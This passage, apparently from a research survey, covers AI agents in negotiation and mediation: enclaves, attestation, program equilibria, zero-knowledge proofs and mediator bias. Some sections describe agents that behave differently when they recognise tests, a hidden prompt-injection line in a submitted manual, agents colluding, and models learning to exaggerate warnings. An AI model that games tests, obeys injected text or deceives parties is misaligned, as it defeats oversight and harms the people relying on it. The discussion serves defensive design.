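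The system signed fingerprints of the model, each input and each answer, so a party could confirm that the agreed model had used the party's actual report. This attestation added less than 0.2% to the running time, after about a minute at the start to fingerprint the model. The check for leaks took longer, raising the time for a typical question about a document from 2–3 seconds to about 11, or about 40 if the answer needed rewriting.

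The task closest to mediation was finding what the parties' collections had in common. With all the protections on, the three models scored 0.64–0.69, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct answer. Attestation would not have caught the errors, because it only proves what the system ran.

### Weak points in the hardware

An enclave can leak information through side channels such as running time, power use or electromagnetic signals. For example, a longer answer takes longer to produce, so running time can reveal an answer's length. Duddu and He padded every answer to a fixed length so that all answers took the same time. A mediator that outputs only "deal possible" would need similar padding if it reasoned first, because it might reason for longer when the two limits were close. Duddu and He did not test attacks on the enclave hardware.

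Erasing data is also difficult. In early 2025, Shumailov and colleagues noted that H100 and H200 chips did not guarantee that data in their own memory stayed secret or that the model retained no trace of it, so operators had to isolate the machine and switch it off and on between uses.

A fingerprint of a model's weights is useful only if somebody can examine those weights, and the companies that make the strongest models don't publish theirs. An open model is easier to verify, but either party can practise on its own copy until it finds wording that tricks the model. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that an open model could inspect private code inside the enclave and report whether the code addresses the users' concerns, though they call this only a soft guarantee.

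Finally, everyone has to trust the chip maker, whose keys make the attestation believable. That may be reasonable for a clinic buying a scanner, but less so for a state negotiating with the country where the chip maker is based.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, calculate how valuable a secret an enclave can safely hold. They propose splitting it among enclaves from different providers, so that at least k of them would have to collude to read it. If each provider has a chance p of being caught and would then pay a penalty C, the secret is safe up to a value of

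k × C × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k.

With a 10% chance of being caught and a $1 million penalty, one provider can safely hold a secret worth about $111,000. A secret that takes five providers to read can be worth about $3.5 million. This assumes that providers are caught independently, which is doubtful if they all use the same chip. The figures also leave out outside hackers, whom the penalty doesn't deter. The agents have to use the secret while they bargain, so either one enclave reassembles it, or the enclaves compute on the pieces, which is much less efficient.

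### Whether agents act on the proof

Stephenson and colleagues designed a scheme for inventors who have to describe an idea before an investor will pay for it, when the investor may then take the idea without paying. The two sides' agents bargain inside an enclave that releases the idea and the payment together if they agree, and deletes everything if they don't. Suppose an idea is worth $1 million with the investor's backing and $400,000 without it. With no protection, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps $400,000. The enclave makes it safe to reveal everything, and an equal split of the extra $600,000 gives the inventor $700,000 and the investor $300,000.

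The scheme needs agents that share information freely when it is safe and withhold it otherwise. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested ten language models as the inventor's agent in 2,000 runs covering ten inventions. They varied the information the agent received about its surroundings and used another model to score how much of the invention the agent disclosed.

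| What the agent was told | Average disclosure (0 = nothing, 1 = everything) |
|---|---|
| There is no enclave | 0.303 |
| There is an enclave | 0.445 |
| There is an enclave, and the attestation check passes | 0.468 |
| There is an enclave, and the attestation check fails | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed. When it passed, seven disclosed more than they had when the enclave was only claimed, and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its disclosure, while GPT-4o disclosed 71% less, perhaps because any mention of a security check made it cautious. On average, an unsupported claim increased disclosure far more than a successful check did beyond that. A dishonest operator could exploit this by falsely claiming to use an enclave.

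The experiment used no real enclave, and an agent may hold back details as a bargaining tactic even when disclosure seems safe. But Bottazzi and Park had also tested the idea in the board game Diplomacy. They expected private talks to produce more alliances, and the models instead formed fewer and weaker ones.

A principal can leave this judgement to ordinary software instead of a language model. The software checks the signature and the fingerprint, and sends the price limit only if both are correct. This works well for a mediator that takes one fixed report from each side. If the agents have to talk inside the enclave, as the inventor's and investor's do, each agent still has to decide how much to say.

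## Verifying an agent's commitment without disclosing its full policy

Attestation can prove what code a mediator runs, but not that the agents will keep a deal. The dealer's agent may agree to release the ultrasound scanner once the clinic has paid, and the clinic then has to judge whether it will. The agents may be able to check this themselves by reading each other's code.

Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studied a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's code before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player gains by submitting a different one. Suppose both players in the dataset swap submit CliqueBot, a program that sends good data if the other program is identical to it and worthless data otherwise. They swap good data and get 2 each, in a single encounter with no court or mediator. A player that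 submitted a program with different code would receive worthless data and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), papers by McAfee and Howard had already described this program in the 1980s. Tennenholtz also proved a general theorem, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates. The theorem resembles Kalai and colleagues' theorem about commitment devices, but covers only payoffs that players can reach by choosing their moves independently.

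In a negotiation, however, an agent that reveals everything can be exploited. If the dealer's agent could read the clinic's agent and its instructions, it would find the $10,000 limit and ask for $10,000. It could also run a copy of the clinic's agent thousands of times to find the arguments that work best on it. An agent therefore needs a way to be believed while revealing much less.

### Programs that don't have to match

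CliqueBot also cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two copies will defect if one has an added comment in its code, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Agents that two firms wrote separately would almost never match.

One solution is to compare the programs' behaviour instead of their text. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), programs use formal proofs to reason about each other's behaviour. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies one such program, DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never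 cooperates with a program that defects.

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough. This is less obvious, since each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Let S be the statement that they both cooperate. If S has a short enough proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. The proof system can also prove this implication. By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S, so both programs find a proof.

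Duclaux and colleagues also settled an open problem about DupocBot's mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove the other program will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. In the dataset swap, DupocBot would get 3 and CupodBot would get 0. An agent that trusts others until it has evidence against them can lose in the same way.

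Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, so they study programs that simulate each other. In the simplest version, a program cooperates without simulating with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. The simulated program may start a simulation of its own, but eventually one of them cooperates without simulating and the chain ends. If ε is 10%, the chain has nine simulations on average. Two such programs always cooperate, and each gets 2. A program that always defects against one of them gets 3 when the other cooperates and 1 when it copies the defection, for an average of 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2.

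With three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, so the process may never stop. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which lets the programs coordinate when they stop. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

### How much the other side has to see

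Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only partial information about each other, such as the other's model family or its answers to some test questions. They prove that this information is useless if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees. The only stable outcomes without randomising are then those that would be stable with no information. In the dataset swap, for example, it doesn't help to know that the other agent runs on a respected company's model if its owner can tell that model to cheat.

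In simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. This could also be dangerous, because AI systems that are supposed to check each other could use the same information to collude. Even a little information can help if it is the right kind. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* studies programs that receive only one number, a measure of how similar they are to each other.

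A certificate therefore has to reveal whatever would change if the agent broke its promise, but it can hide the rest of the agent's policy. A third party could certify four things.

| Certificate | Claim in the scanner sale | What the verifier sees | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | the dealer is running a particular version of a known program | a signed fingerprint of the code | which version it is, but not how it behaves |
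| Property | the program will release the scanner once the agreed price arrives | the code, or a proof about it | that the program has this property |
| Conduct | after agreeing to the sale, the agent offered the scanner to nobody else | a log of its messages | whether it kept its promise, after the event |
| Ability to perform | the dealer owns the scanner and the clinic has $9,000 | ownership papers and a bank statement | yes or no |

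These certificates often depend on one another. A proof that a program will release the scanner is of little use unless the clinic knows that the dealer is running that program. A record of conduct deters cheating only if someone can punish a cheating agent or recognise it next time. Even an honest agent can't deliver a scanner that its owner has already sold.

### Proofs that hide the details

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove to a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. If the clinic's bank signed a record of the clinic's balance, the clinic could prove that it had at least $9,000 without revealing the exact balance.

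The same method can show that a particular model wrote a message. In *NanoZK* (2026), the verifier sees the model's output and a fingerprint of its weights, but not the weights themselves or the input. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how such proofs work:

1. The model's owner publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a short fingerprint that hides the weights but stops the owner from changing them later.
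2. The owner runs the model and writes the whole calculation as a set of equations.
3. The owner proves that it knows weights and intermediate results that satisfy all the equations.
4. The verifier sends random challenges, which a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

Checking a proof is quick. For example, checking a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 short rounds of challenges. Producing the proof takes much longer. The figures below come from different hardware and security levels, so they are only a rough guide.

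| What the proof covers | Model size | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One run of the model over 2,048 tokens (zkLLM) | 13 billion parameters | 13 minutes |
| A whole generated text (DeepProve) | 270 million | 0.7–0.9 seconds per token |
| A sequence of up to 16,000 tokens (Attestable) | 31 billion | 0.02 seconds per token |
| Performance on 512 tokens chosen by an auditor (zkLLMPoT) | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

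Proofs of a language model's output have quickly become faster to produce. A language model runs once for every token it writes, and *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer one run at a time would take about 18 days. At the rate that the company Attestable reports for its system, proving a 16,000-token sequence takes about five minutes on one H100 chip. The system rounds some of the model's calculations to whole numbers, so the proof applies to a slightly altered model. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable had not said by August 2026 which proof system it uses, so outsiders could not judge how hard it would be to forge a proof.

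Spot checks take much less computation than full proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the model's owner commits to every intermediate value in a run and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took about 6 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. However, each check reveals some of the model's weights, and it can miss errors elsewhere in the network.

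Even a full proof shows only that certain weights turned some input into the message. If the input stays hidden, the clinic could be telling an approved model to lie. The proof would also have to cover the instructions, perhaps by showing that they match a text both sides have approved, except for a price limit that stays hidden. Xia and colleagues add that an owner can choose weights that make a large model work like a much smaller one, and the proof will still pass.

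### What proofs can cover and what needs testing

The software around a model is easier to certify than the model itself. Suppose a clinic is buying a scanner from a dealer whose agent is a language model. The model negotiates freely, but only a small separate program can sign the transfer of the scanner. If someone proves that this program always signs once the agreed payment arrives, the clinic can rely on the transfer whatever the model writes.

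Proofs about software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to inputs under 64 MB and to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system. Within those limits, the proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks.

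The clinic needs a different kind of proof, one that shows the dealer's program does what the contract requires. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove. For example, the program might follow a rule that counts a payment as received while the bank can still reverse it. A proof that the program follows this rule would be correct, but the dealer could still lose the scanner without getting paid.

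For the language model itself, most of the evidence comes from tests. If a model breaks its promise with probability p in each test, independently of the others, it passes n tests in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that fails 0.1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests. So if a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its owner can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 0.1%. That rate would still mean about ten broken promises in 10,000 deals. In general, the limit after n clean tests is about 3/n, so showing that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about 3 million clean tests.

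Owners can also abuse this kind of evidence. Suppose an owner runs 3,000 tests on each of ten versions of an agent, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and shows the clinic only a version that passed every test. There is a 40% chance that at least one version will pass them all. To prevent this, the owner should have to commit to one version before an outsider chooses the tests.

With the method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the owner could prove how well the model performs on inputs chosen by an auditor without handing over the model. The owner would first publish a fingerprint of the weights. Proving time grew more slowly than model size, from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. If each test fitted into 512 tokens, proving the results of 3,000 tests on the larger model would take about four and a half days on one chip.

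The 0.1% limit applies only to situations like those tested. This is a serious weakness in a negotiation, because an opponent can look for untested situations.

### Revealing secrets only to agents that reveal theirs

An agent may be willing to share private information only if the other side does the same and can't exploit it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) models this by giving each agent a device that reads the other agents' devices, then determines whether to reveal the agent's private information and what move to make. If every agent uses the agreed device, they all reveal their information and carry out an agreed plan. If one agent uses a different device, the others tell it nothing and punish it.

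In their example, country 1 offers country 2 a share of some disputed territory, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Suppose the territory is worth 100 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 20. There is a 30% chance that country 2 is strong and would win 80% of the time. Otherwise, it is weak and would win 30% of the time. Fighting is therefore worth 60 to a strong country 2 and 10 to a weak one.

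Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2 is weak or strong. If it offers 60, country 2 will accept either way, and country 1 keeps 40. If it offers 10, only a weak country 2 will accept, and country 1 gets 0.7 × 90 = 63 on average, because fighting a strong opponent is worth nothing to it. So it offers 10, and there is a 30% chance of war.

A strong country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences. If country 1 could use this knowledge for a sneak attack that lowers country 2's payoff by 10, a strong country 2 would get only 50 by admitting inspectors, so it does better to fight. With the devices, it can reveal everything on condition that country 1 is committed to an agreed split and no sneak attack. Suppose a strong country 2 gets 65 from the split and a weak one gets 15. Country 1 then averages 0.3 × 35 + 0.7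 × 85 = 70. This avoids war and is better for country 1 and for both types of country 2.

Di Giovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, a general result about which outcomes these devices can support in equilibrium. The payoffs must meet two conditions:

- **They are feasible.** Some plan produces them. The plan can depend on everyone's private information and on a random signal that all the agents can see.
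- **They are interim individually rational.** Each agent, knowing only its own private information, expects at least as much as it could get if the others pooled their information and worked together to punish it.

In symbols, let tᵢ be agent i's private information, t everyone's private information, and xᵢ(tᵢ) what agent i expects from the plan. Let τ be the punishment, which the others carry out without revealing their information to agent i. There must be some τ for which

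xᵢ(tᵢ) ≥ max over aᵢ of E[uᵢ(t, aᵢ, τ) | tᵢ] for every tᵢ,

where aᵢ is agent i's move and uᵢ is its payoff.

The plan doesn't have to be incentive compatible, because the model assumes that agents can't fake what they reveal. The agents can therefore exceed Myerson and Satterthwaite's bound. In the scanner sale, they could reveal their true figures and trade whenever the buyer's limit exceeded the seller's floor, which would raise the average gain from $281 to the full $333.

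But the clinic would have to prove its true limit, and inspectors can't observe how much a clinic is willing to pay. Its agent's code shows only the limit the clinic wrote down. If the clinic expects the dealer's agent to see this figure, it can write $9,000 when its true limit is $10,000.

Di Giovanni and Clifton also designed a program that simulates the others, so the agents don't need identical devices. With a small probability ε, the program reveals its information or makes the agreed move without checking the others, so the chain of simulations can end. An agent can exploit this by cheating, but it gains at most u × [1/(1 − ε)² − 1], where u is the highest payoff in the game. When ε is 1%, this is about 2% of u.

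The agents could read each other's code safely by putting copies of themselves in a sealed environment. The copies would inspect each other in full but report only what their devices had agreed to reveal. If either copy tried to pass on anything else, the environment would delete its contents.

### When the agents still need a third party

In theory, then, agents can reach efficient deals without a mediator, but Di Giovanni and Clifton present this as an ideal that AI systems could not meet in 2023. In practice, a third party could still help in several ways.

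A mediator can check facts without passing on everything it sees. In the war example, an inspector trusted by both sides could report that country 2 was strong without revealing country 2's weak point. Country 1 would then offer 60, and the countries could avoid war without any special devices.

A third party can also examine agents that can't understand each other. Di Giovanni and Clifton warn that separately trained neural networks may not be able to read each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. An auditor could examine an agent once and certify it to thousands of others.

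A split in which country 2 gets 61 or 11 is better for everyone than the risk of war, and so is one in which it gets 65 or 15. But devices that expect different splits will punish each other. As with other commitment devices, a mediator could also propose a single plan, so that they all expect the same split.

### Three ways to get around a certificate

The dealer could show the clinic a certified agent and then replace it with another one. To prevent this, the clinic has to check the agent when it acts, not just when it is inspected. One way is to let only the certified program use the key that signs the transfer, which attestation hardware can help enforce. This makes updates inconvenient, because any change to a model's weights changes its fingerprint, and the old test results may no longer apply.

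The dealer could also act through a channel the certificate doesn't cover. Its agent might keep every promise while an employee sells the scanner to someone else by phone. The clinic would see the same certificate either way, so it doesn't deter the dealer from doing this. The dealer could offer better assurance by storing the scanner in a warehouse that releases it only with the agent's signature, or by leaving a deposit worth more than it could gain by selling the scanner twice.

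The hardest case is a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Di Giovanni and Clifton's program addresses a similar problem. Other programs could cooperate in a simulation and defect in the real game if they could detect the difference, so the program hides how deep in the chain of simulations they are. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests can deter cheating only if an agent can't distinguish them from real interactions.

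Suppose an agent mistakes one test in 100 for a real deal and breaks its promise in 10% of the deals that it thinks are real. It will fail 0.1% of its tests, so it has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. If it recognises every test, it will pass them all and still break its promise in 10% of real deals.

Auditing real deals avoids this problem. Xia and colleagues suggest that an AI provider could commit to its calculations as it makes them, then prove only a random sample of them. If an auditor chooses one deal in ten at random after the agent has acted, the agent can't know in advance which deals will be audited. An agent that could gain $1,000 by breaking a promise would lose on average if the penalty were more than $10,000. But someone would need to be able to collect the penalty, and nine times out of ten the clinic would lose its scanner without the auditor noticing.

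## Impartiality: whether a machine mediator is neutral and can be believed

A mediator is neutral if it favours neither party. It can keep every secret, run exactly the code it announced and still favour one side. Whether the parties think it is neutral is a separate question, and so is whether they believe what it tells them.

Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, explains that Norway, while mediating in Sri Lanka's civil war, supported the Tamil Tigers' peace organisation because the talks needed it, and came to look partial to the rebels. Treating both sides identically would have risked undermining the weaker one. An AI mediator could face the same dilemma if one party's agent ran on a much weaker model and needed more help.

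### Why a party may not believe a peacemaker

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that a mediator with no interest except peace can't credibly warn a party that its opponent will fight. The argument has six steps:

1. Party A doesn't know whether party B would fight, and B can't settle the matter by saying so, because it would say so anyway.
2. The mediator has some evidence of its own about B, but can only describe it, not prove it.
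3. A offers B more if it thinks B will fight.
4. A larger offer makes a fight less likely.
5. A mediator that cares only about avoiding a fight will therefore say that B will fight, whatever its evidence suggests.
6. A knows this, so it ignores the warning even when the warning is true.

Suppose A holds $60 of a $100 prize and B holds $40 (Kydd's illustrative figures, scaled up). A would win a fight 40% of the time, and fighting would cost it $30. B's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40, and only B knows it. B expects $60 minus this cost from a fight, so it would rather fight than keep its $40 if the cost is below $20. The mediator's evidence about whether B would rather fight is right 60% of the time.

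| If A believes the mediator | Mediator says B probably won't fight | Mediator says B probably will fight |
|---|---|---|
| A's offer to B | $50 | $58.33 |
| Chance of a fight when the evidence suggests B won't fight | 20% | 3% |
| Chance of a fight when the evidence suggests B will fight | 30% | 5% |

The warning lowers the risk of a fight in both cases, so a mediator whose only goal is peace always gives it. A therefore learns nothing from it, offers $55 and faces a 12.5% chance of a fight.

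A mediator that shares A's interests doesn't want A to give money away needlessly, so A can believe it when it advises a concession. If a fight would also cost the mediator $30, it reports its evidence honestly as long as it values each dollar A keeps at between about $0.78 and $1.38 of its own. It exaggerates the danger if it values A's money less than this, and plays the danger down if it values A's money more.

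Kydd's cases are the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, had an envoy tell Argentina's ruler that Britain would fight. This was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and the warning failed. In 1999, Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, told Slobodan Milošević to take a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's proposals. (Kydd notes that others doubt whether the threat of invasion mattered.)

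Kydd concludes that a mediator reduces the risk of conflict if the parties believe it, but it doesn't with these figures. The evidence points each way half the time, so honest advice leads to a 20% risk in half of the disputes and 5% in the rest, an average of 12.5%. The risk is the same with no advice, because A also uses the information to offer less when it thinks it can. Advice helps more when A would otherwise concede nothing. If B's cost could be as high as $80, honest advice would cut the risk from 25% to about 21%.

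### Replies and evidence from human mediation

Robert Rauchhaus (2006) used a similar model and found that impartial mediators do better than biased ones. He and Kydd disagree partly because they define bias differently. Kydd calls a mediator biased if it ranks the possible deals as one party does, while Rauchhaus calls it biased if its favourite deal lies outside the range between the two parties' favourites.

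*Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (Salamanca, 2023) makes a more basic objection. Mediators usually learn about the parties by talking to them in private, and can commit in advance to a known plan for passing on what they hear. A mediator that follows such a plan and has no stake in the result does not need to take sides to be trustworthy.

A mediator that gives both sides equal weight can still choose a plan that favours one of them. In one of Salamanca's examples, an informed party reports to a mediator, which advises a decision-maker. The best plan for the decision-maker raises its expected payoff by 1 and lowers the informed party's by 0.6. A mediator that maximises the sum of the two payoffs would choose this plan, and so would one working only for the decision-maker.

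Kydd considered mediators that follow a fixed rule and dismissed them in a footnote. Such a mediator is "really an automaton", he wrote, and must sometimes allow a conflict that it knows how to prevent. No state that wanted peace would do that. Being an automaton is much less of an objection when the mediator is software.

The evidence from real conflicts is mixed. Svensson's data on civil wars from 1989 to 2003 suggest that mediators with ties to the government were particularly effective at securing settlements. Peace agreements reached since 1989 with the help of biased mediators were also more likely to include power-sharing and security guarantees. But in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, Beber (2012) argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to take it on. If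 so, comparing the success rates of the mediators that did take part could be misleading.

Little of this evidence applies to software. Many of these mediators were states with money and armies, and Svensson attributes part of their success to protecting their own side or getting it to comply. An AI mediator that can only send messages has no such influence.

### Models that developers reward for settlements

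A language model trained to reach settlements has the credibility problem that Kydd describes. Training would reward warnings that produce concessions whether or not they were true, so the model could learn to exaggerate without anybody intending it. Human mediators can have the same incentive. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, they earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3 if the parties agreed and no bonus if either party walked away.

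Rewarding joint gains instead of agreements wouldn't solve the problem, because the false warning raises joint gains too. A needless concession moves money from A to B without changing the total, while a fight destroys some of it.

A published rule can remove the incentive, for example by requiring the mediator to report exactly what its evidence suggests, with attestation to show that it runs this rule. This works best when the rule is an ordinary program, because written instructions have to be interpreted by a model, which may favour one side. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models still favoured their own answers when marking against fixed criteria. To check whether familiarity explained this, the researchers compared answers that nine open-weight judges found equally predictable. On a ratio where anything above 1 indicates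 self-preference, the judges scored 1.48 on a coding test for the most predictable answers, and 1.03, close to no bias, on a health test.

A public record could also make a mediator more credible. Svensson argues that mediators from inside a conflict have a strong reason not to lie, because they will have to deal with the parties again. An AI mediator might handle thousands of disputes, so a record of its warnings could help reveal whether it is honest. In the $100 example, an honest mediator would warn of a fight about half the time, and the chance of it giving 20 warnings in a row would be about one in a million. But somebody would have to collect and publish the totals, and the parties would need to know roughly how often a warning is justified.

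### Bias towards familiar models and familiar text

A model can also favour one side by accident, for example because of how that side writes. Unlike the bias Kydd describes, this doesn't make the model more credible, because a model that favours A's writing style has no particular reason to protect A's financial interests.

One possible cause is that the mediator and one party's agent run on the same model, or on models from the same maker. In the jersey dispute, the buyer and the AI mediator were both OpenAI models. The researchers told the mediator to be neutral, but that doesn't guarantee it was. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that judge models that handle both images and text favoured their own outputs. In 9 of the 12 pairings between different models built on the Qwen family, the judge also favoured the other model's outputs. That is suggestive, but 12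 coin tosses would produce at least nine heads about 7% of the time.

Much of the self-preference in earlier studies may not be real. A judge may pick its own wrong answer to a hard question simply because it is unsure which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and checking whether the judge's preference changed. Across reproductions of four well-known studies, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results that had shown a bias were no longer statistically significant.

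A mediator may be influenced more by the label on a submission than by who wrote it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list, so the judges couldn't identify the source by its writing style. They showed no preference for their own selections when they weren't told the source. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. An agent could exploit this by telling the mediator that they run on the same model, so a mediator should not be told which model an agent runs on.

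An AI mediator may favor a submission written by an AI agent over one written by a person. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had models choose between descriptions of products and scientific papers, some written by people and others by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly preferred the AI-written versions. A reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), did not detect any extra preference among models for their own text. This suggests little risk of bias when both parties use AI agents, even if one agent uses the same model as the mediator. The risk is greater when a small firm's owner writes one submission and an AI agent writes the other.

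Mediators that redraft submissions or proposals can introduce their own bias. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) asked models to improve people's social media posts and measured how the opinions in them changed. One small model, Gemma-3-12B, shifted posts in favour of every topic except atheism, which it shifted them against. The models expressed positive opinions of atheism when asked directly, so asking a mediator for its views won't reliably reveal how it will edit a contract.

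### Intermediaries that profit from their position

The mediator's operator may also want a particular result, or a share of it. Blockchains, for example, have automated third parties with this kind of interest. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* how users submit transactions to a block producer, which decides their order and makes them final. The block producer sees the transactions before they take effect and can simulate the results of adding a trade of its own.

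Suppose a user offers to buy 1,000 tokens at up to $1.05 each when the price is $1. The block producer can buy first, which pushes the price up, let the user's order go through at $1.05, and then sell its own tokens at the higher price. The user pays up to $50 more than necessary. A dishonest mediator could do much the same in the scanner sale. Its operator, knowing both sides' limits, could buy the scanner for $8,000 and resell it to the clinic for $10,000.

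Sun and colleagues give another example from auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 90, 65 and 40, the winner should pay 65. An auctioneer that sees them all can add a fake bid of 89 and collect 24 more.

A party can also bribe the mediator. In one of their examples, a mediator decides at random which of two cars goes first at a junction. A driver gets 4.3 on average from an honest draw and 7 from its favourite result, so it could pay up to about 2.7 to fix the draw. The other driver can't prove anything from one draw, because an honest draw gives the same result a third of the time. The same result ten times in a row would be much stronger evidence, since an honest mediator would produce it in only one of every 59,049 sets of ten draws on average.

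Sun and colleagues distinguish between systems that use cryptography to prevent cheating and those that watch for and punish it. In 2023, most systems in use relied on punishment because prevention was more complicated and expensive. Punishment works poorly when a single act of cheating can pay far more than the penalty, and they cite a case with losses of $20 million. An AI mediator that usually handles small purchases might therefore be safe for those but not for a very large one.

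### Manipulation by a party

A language model reads its operator's instructions and the parties' submissions as text, so a party can try to hide instructions in its submission. The dealer's agent might add a line to page 30 of the scanner's manual telling the mediator to treat $9,500 as the lowest fair price. The clinic wouldn't see that line if submissions were private.

It is unclear how often this would work on a current mediator, but Duddu and He produced leaks with carefully worded questions, which suggests that the danger is real. A mediator can limit the danger by accepting only numbers and fixed options, but then it can't judge reports in ordinary language. A compromise is to have one model turn each submission into a form, let that party check its own form, and give the mediator only the forms. A hidden instruction could still affect the model that fills in the form, but only by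 changing which of the permitted entries that model chooses.

A party can also interfere with messages. Sun and colleagues expect agents to try flooding the network to keep the other side's message from reaching the mediator. If the mediator then treated silence as a refusal to take part, it would punish the victim. Requiring a signed receipt for every report would at least let the victim show something had gone wrong.

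### Swapping the labels

One test for bias is to swap the parties' names and see whether the proposal changes. Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, disagree about how to divide $100,000 left over from a cancelled project, and each submits a file setting out its case. The tester runs the mediator with the correct names on the files and with the names swapped, and also changes which file comes first, because order can affect a model's judgement.

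| Amount the mediator proposes for File 1 | File 1 comes first | File 1 comes second |
|---|---|---|
| File 1 carries Alder's name | $61,000 | $55,000 |
| File 1 carries Birch's name | $53,000 | $47,000 |

File 1 gets an average of $58,000 under Alder's name and $50,000 under Birch's. The average of all four results is $54,000, so the name is worth $4,000 to Alder. By the same calculation, coming first is worth $3,000 to either file. The mediator could correct for both by proposing $54,000 for Alder and $46,000 for Birch.

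A language model may give a different answer each time it runs. If its proposals for the same input typically vary by about $10,000 (one standard deviation), an $8,000 difference between single runs under each name is only weak evidence of bias. With 25 runs under each name, the standard error of the difference falls to about $2,800, so an $8,000 gap would be fairly strong evidence. Testers can easily repeat a case this many times with software, but not with a human mediator, who would remember it.

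The test misses any bias that moves with the file. If Alder's agent writes in a style that the mediator prefers, or hides an instruction that favours whoever submitted the file, File 1 will do well under either name and the bias will look like a stronger case. Replacing the names also doesn't help much if the facts reveal which firm is which. In a sale, the tester can't swap buyer and seller without changing the dispute.

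A mediator can pass the test and still be dishonest. One that falsely warned each firm that the other was about to sue would treat Alder and Birch alike. To detect the false warnings, the tester would have to compare them with the mediator's evidence.

### Choosing mediators and auditing them

Letting both parties choose the mediator prevents one side from imposing its own, but their consent doesn't show that the mediator is neutral. *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper, finds that parties accept a biased mediator if private information is a serious enough problem and the bias isn't too large, and that such a mediator can then be as effective as an unbiased one. Salamanca adds that parties with something to hide may accept a mediator they expect to favour the other side, because refusing would expose them if only parties like them refused.

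An audit can look for bias that label-swapping misses. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) describes a method for medical answers that could also work for submissions. Several models rank the same answers, and the researchers compare the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside models give it, after correcting for the answer's position in the list. Suppose outside models rank Alder's submission third on average, and a mediator running on the same model as Alder's agent ranks it first. The two-place gap suggests that the mediator favours the submission for a reason the other models don't share. An audit of past cases may still miss an operator that cheats only for one important client, and it can't detect a preference that all the models share.

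Using several mediators can help if their biases differ. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2023) finds that having third parties biased towards each side improves the prospects for peace, because it eases both sides' worries about commitment. AI agents could do the same by having each party choose one model and asking both models to approve the proposal. In Kydd's example, a model that shared A's interests could examine the evidence about B and tell A whether to concede, and A would have reason to believe it.

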